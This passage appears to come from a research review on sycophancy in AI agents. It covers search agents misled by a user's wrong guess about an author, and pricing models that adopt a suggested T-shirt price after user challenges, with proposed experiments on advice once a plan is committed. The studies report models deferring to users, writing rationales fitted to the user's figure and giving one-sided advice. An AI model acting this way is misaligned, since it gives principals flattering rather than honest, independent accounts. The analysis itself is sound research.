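| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
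| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

Luna and Sol usually failed to find the contrary evidence. When they were told the principal's wrong belief, the share of queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. Searching for Corvane is an obvious way to check whether she was the author, but the tool matches keywords, so these queries mostly returned documents that credited her. A search engine that matched meaning might have returned more contrary documents, so part of the loss may be specific to this tool.

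Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary evidence but didn't open it. GLM-5, Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened it nearly as often as before, but were more likely to give the wrong answer anyway.

Deference is a more likely explanation for GLM-5's errors than for Sol's. Sol never gave the user's answer in the 66 worlds where it opened a document contradicting the user's belief, so it seems to have been willing to contradict the user but bad at collecting the evidence it needed. Those worlds may have been unusually easy, though, since Sol's own searches determined which worlds were included. GLM-5 read the evidence and still gave the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. It might also have used the user's belief to settle a conflict between documents. That would be reasonable with a well-informed user, but this one gave no source and admitted to being unsure.

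### When trusting the user pays

Xiao and Yu also ran a version in which the user's belief was correct. It raised accuracy for all nine agents, by between 2.0 and 30.5 points. Luna gained the most. If users are right with probability r, the average change in Luna's accuracy is about

30.5 × r − 43.5 × (1 − r),

which is positive when r is above about 0.59. Luna's reliance on the user would therefore help on average if most users had good hunches. But a user who asks for a check wants to know whether this particular hunch is right, and Luna is a poor guide to that. Since a correct belief raised its accuracy by 30.5 points, it can't have been right more than 69.5% of the time with no belief, or more than 26% with the wrong one. Opus 5 shows that this trade-off is avoidable, because it gained from correct beliefs and had no detectable loss from wrong ones.

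In another version, the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only detected effect was GLM-5's gain of 9.5. An agent that knows nothing about an invented world may have no specific name to propose, so its hypothesis may differ from a user's in content as well as in source. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that agents trust a user's hypothesis more than their own.

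Being swayed by a user's belief also seems to be separate from persisting in failed work. Opus 5 sometimes failed to leave the fabricated dead end but resisted the user's mistake. Luna almost always left the dead end but was the agent most affected by the user's belief. MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected by the dead end but lost 21.5 points in this test. Testing an agent for only one of these failings could easily miss the other.

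### Two corrective instructions

Xiao and Yu tried two additions to the standing instructions on six of the agents, always with the wrong belief present. One told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

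| | Search for contrary evidence | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling the agent to search for contrary evidence recovered nearly all of Sol's loss and about two thirds of Luna's. Telling it to read both sides recovered less, probably because that instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen. An agent that has searched only for Corvane may never have come across Vantiel.

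When instructed to search for contrary evidence, MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. This agent already tended to misjudge conflicting documents, so reading more may have given it more chances to do so. The instruction can also backfire when an agent's leading hypothesis is correct, because the agent then looks for documents that support the user's mistake.

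GLM-5 gained 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 it had lost, so the instruction must have done more than cancel the user's influence. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in about a fifth of worlds even when no user had stated a belief, and the instruction may have helped it decide. Testing both instructions with no stated belief would show how much of the improvement comes from better searching in general. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory.

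### A suggested price

Business advice often has a range of defensible answers, which gives an adviser more room to agree with its principal than the author question, where the agent can look up the right answer. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a senior pricing strategist and read a brief stating that the shirt cost $12 to make, that comparable shirts sold for $40 to $95, and that luxury ones sold for $100 to $180. When given no suggestion, Haiku recommended an average of $63.71 and GPT-5.4 Mini an average of $56.97.

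They varied four things:

- the suggested price, from $10 to $1,000
- its source, such as an intern, the user's manager, another language model or the consulting firm McKinsey
- whether the suggestion came before or after the model's first recommendation
- how much financial detail the brief contained.

The user always presented the figure as someone else's. The experiment therefore measures the influence of a figure the principal passes on, which is weaker than a belief the principal states.

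When the suggestion came first, both models moved towards plausible figures. The simplest measure of this pull would be how far a suggestion moves the average price, but that can mislead. When an intern suggested $58, which was GPT-5.4 Mini's own usual price, the model recommended about $63, so merely mentioning an intern's figure raised its price. Comparing a low suggestion with a high one removes any such general shift:

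pull = (price after high suggestion − price after low suggestion) / (high suggestion − low suggestion).

A pull of 0 means that the model ignores the figure, and 1 means that its price moves dollar for dollar. These values use suggestions about 20% below and 20% above each model's usual price:

| | Intern | User's manager | McKinsey | Average of all seven sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
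| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that GPT-5.4 Mini responds mainly to the suggested figure rather than its source once the figure differs from the model's own price. That is true of the high suggestion, which raised the model's price by about $11 or $12 whoever made it. But the source mattered for the low suggestion, which lowered the model's price by only $0.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.60 when it came from McKinsey.

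Part of this pull may be reasonable trust. Suppose the model and the source both estimate the best price, with independent errors whose typical sizes are m and s. The most accurate combination gives the source a weight of

m² / (m² + s²).

Haiku's weight of 0.63 for McKinsey is right if McKinsey's typical error is about 0.77 times Haiku's, and its weight of 0.30 for the intern is right if the intern's typical error is about 1.5 times Haiku's. Neither assumption is absurd. GPT-5.4 Mini's weight of 0.52 for the intern is harder to defend, because it implies that the intern is slightly more accurate than the model. Since nobody knows the best price for the shirt, the experiment can't show that any of these weights is wrong.

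Both models also gave less weight to implausible figures. A suggestion of $10, which is below the cost of making the shirt, lowered Haiku's price by $0.91 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini's by $5.26. Neither model recommended $10, $160 or $1,000 when that price was suggested before its first answer.

### The same figure after the model has answered

In the other version, the model gave its price first. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and relayed the suggestion. If the model kept its price, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times.

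After one challenge, Haiku usually adopted a plausible suggested price exactly. It did so in 99.6% of conversations for $52 and 97.5% for $78, compared with 23.2% and 14.8% when the suggestion came first. It also accepted $30 in 83.5% of conversations, although that price would leave the company $18 after making the shirt, less than the $25 to $40 cost of winning a customer given in the brief. Haiku accepted $160 in 12.6% of conversations after one challenge and 83.4% by the end. In one exchange, it moved from $48 to $160 on an intern's suggestion and justified the new price by placing the shirt in the luxury category.

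GPT-5.4 Mini was more stable. After one challenge, it adopted the low figure of $47 in 25.9% of conversations and the high figure of $70 in 32.1%. Both rates rose to about 68% by the end. It never adopted $10, $160 or $1,000.

Reasonable trust can't easily explain the change in Haiku. An intern's opinion is equally informative before and after the model has answered, so its timing should barely affect the final price. Deference is more plausible, since the question implies that the user is dissatisfied. The model might also be obeying the user, because someone who keeps repeating a figure may seem to have settled on it and to want a rationale. The user is entitled to set the price, but a rationale written to fit it is not independent advice.

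Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the difference to timing, but the wording changed too. The early suggestion came with a neutral "please also note", and the later one with a challenge. They didn't test a late suggestion without a challenge, or a challenge without a suggested price. Either test could show whether the user's challenge, the suggested price or the combination caused the reversal.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef did not test a remedy, but they did rerun the early suggestions with less informative briefs, which either replaced the costs and margins with ranges or left some of them out. Neither version made the models more resistant. Haiku adopted the high figure exactly in 14.8% of cases with the full brief and 27.2% when the target margin and the cost of winning a customer were missing. They infer that more information alone is unlikely to solve the problem, but they never gave the models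 more information than the original brief contained. They also tried Gemini 3 Flash and dropped it because its answers were unstable and showed little sensitivity to the suggestions, so the results may overstate how common this susceptibility is.

### Separating deference from escalation

Neither experiment tests escalation on the principal's behalf. The user asking about the tables has invested nothing in Corvane, and the T-shirt hasn't failed. The pricing brief mentions a completed first production run, but it does so in every condition, so the money already spent can't explain any difference between conditions.

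The most informative test would involve a principal who has spent a lot of money on a failing project and now wants to stop. A deferential adviser would agree to stop, while one that escalates on the principal's behalf would argue for finishing because of the money already spent. Tests in which the principal wants to continue can't distinguish deference from escalation, since both lead to the same recommendation. Researchers could test whether the adviser trusts the principal's judgment by varying what the principal knows. An adviser should follow a principal who has seen confidential sales figures more readily than one who has read only the same report as the adviser.

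Deferential advice also doesn't necessarily make the principal's decision worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people said which way they were leaning on a decision and then consulted a model. The model gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought people's decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, rather than pushing them further the way they already leaned. One-sided advice can still contain a counterargument that the person hadn't considered. These people had only a leaning, though, and someone who has already committed money may respond differently. Human decision-makers whose experts recommended continuing a failing project did escalate further.

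### Advice after the principal has committed

A decision that the principal has carried out may be harder to drop than a belief, because they may have spent money and risked their reputation on it, and other people may be relying on it. An adviser might therefore be more reluctant to criticise a plan that is already under way. A direct test would be to describe the same plan to different advisers as under consideration, final, funded or in progress, and measure whether they still report its flaws. A search found no such experiment, although several studies come close.

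*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) comes closest to varying the user's commitment. The study asked 14 openly available models 42,000 factual questions, with the user proposing an answer in one of 21 ways. In one version the user added, "I already submitted my response but wanted to confirm", and in another the user was still exploring the options. Accuracy differed by at most 4 percentage points between the two. It also differed by at most 2 points between a user who would evaluate the model's response and one who professed trust in AI. But someone who has submitted a wrong trivia answer has little invested in it, so this is weak evidence about how models would advise on a funded project.

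The largest effect in that study came from presenting the opinion as shared. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked "What do we think the answer is?", wrong opinions lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Seo and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, but repeating X also literally answers the question, because the user has just told the model what "we" think.

Other tests of advice use decisions that have not yet been made. In the financial, medical, educational and legal scenarios of *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), the user is always "considering" a step, such as putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how well models find deficiencies in initial proposals for software that no one has built yet. Malberg and colleagues' battery does include decisions already made, but by the model or an independent actor rather than by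 a principal the model is advising.

Barkett and colleagues' adviser study includes a principal who had already invested in a failing division, but he was only planning his next investment. The study therefore doesn't show what the model would have advised if he had already transferred that money.

A good test of advice after commitment would need a flaw that the principal can still act on. If a company has signed an overpriced contract it can't cancel, an adviser that says little about the price may be concentrating on what can still change. If the company can cancel for free for another month, the price matters as much after signing as before. The experimenter could ask the adviser for help with the next step, rather than whether the plan is good, and record separately whether it mentions the flaw and whether it recommends cancelling. An adviser that mentions the flaw but recommends carrying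 on has still given its principal the information needed to decide otherwise.

An experimenter would also have to give the same request to advisers whose principal has not yet signed. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake an ordinary oversight for reluctance to criticise a signed contract, because models often miss problems that nobody has pointed out. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks without hinting at the kind of problem each one posed, and the best model met the essential criteria on only 27.9% of them.
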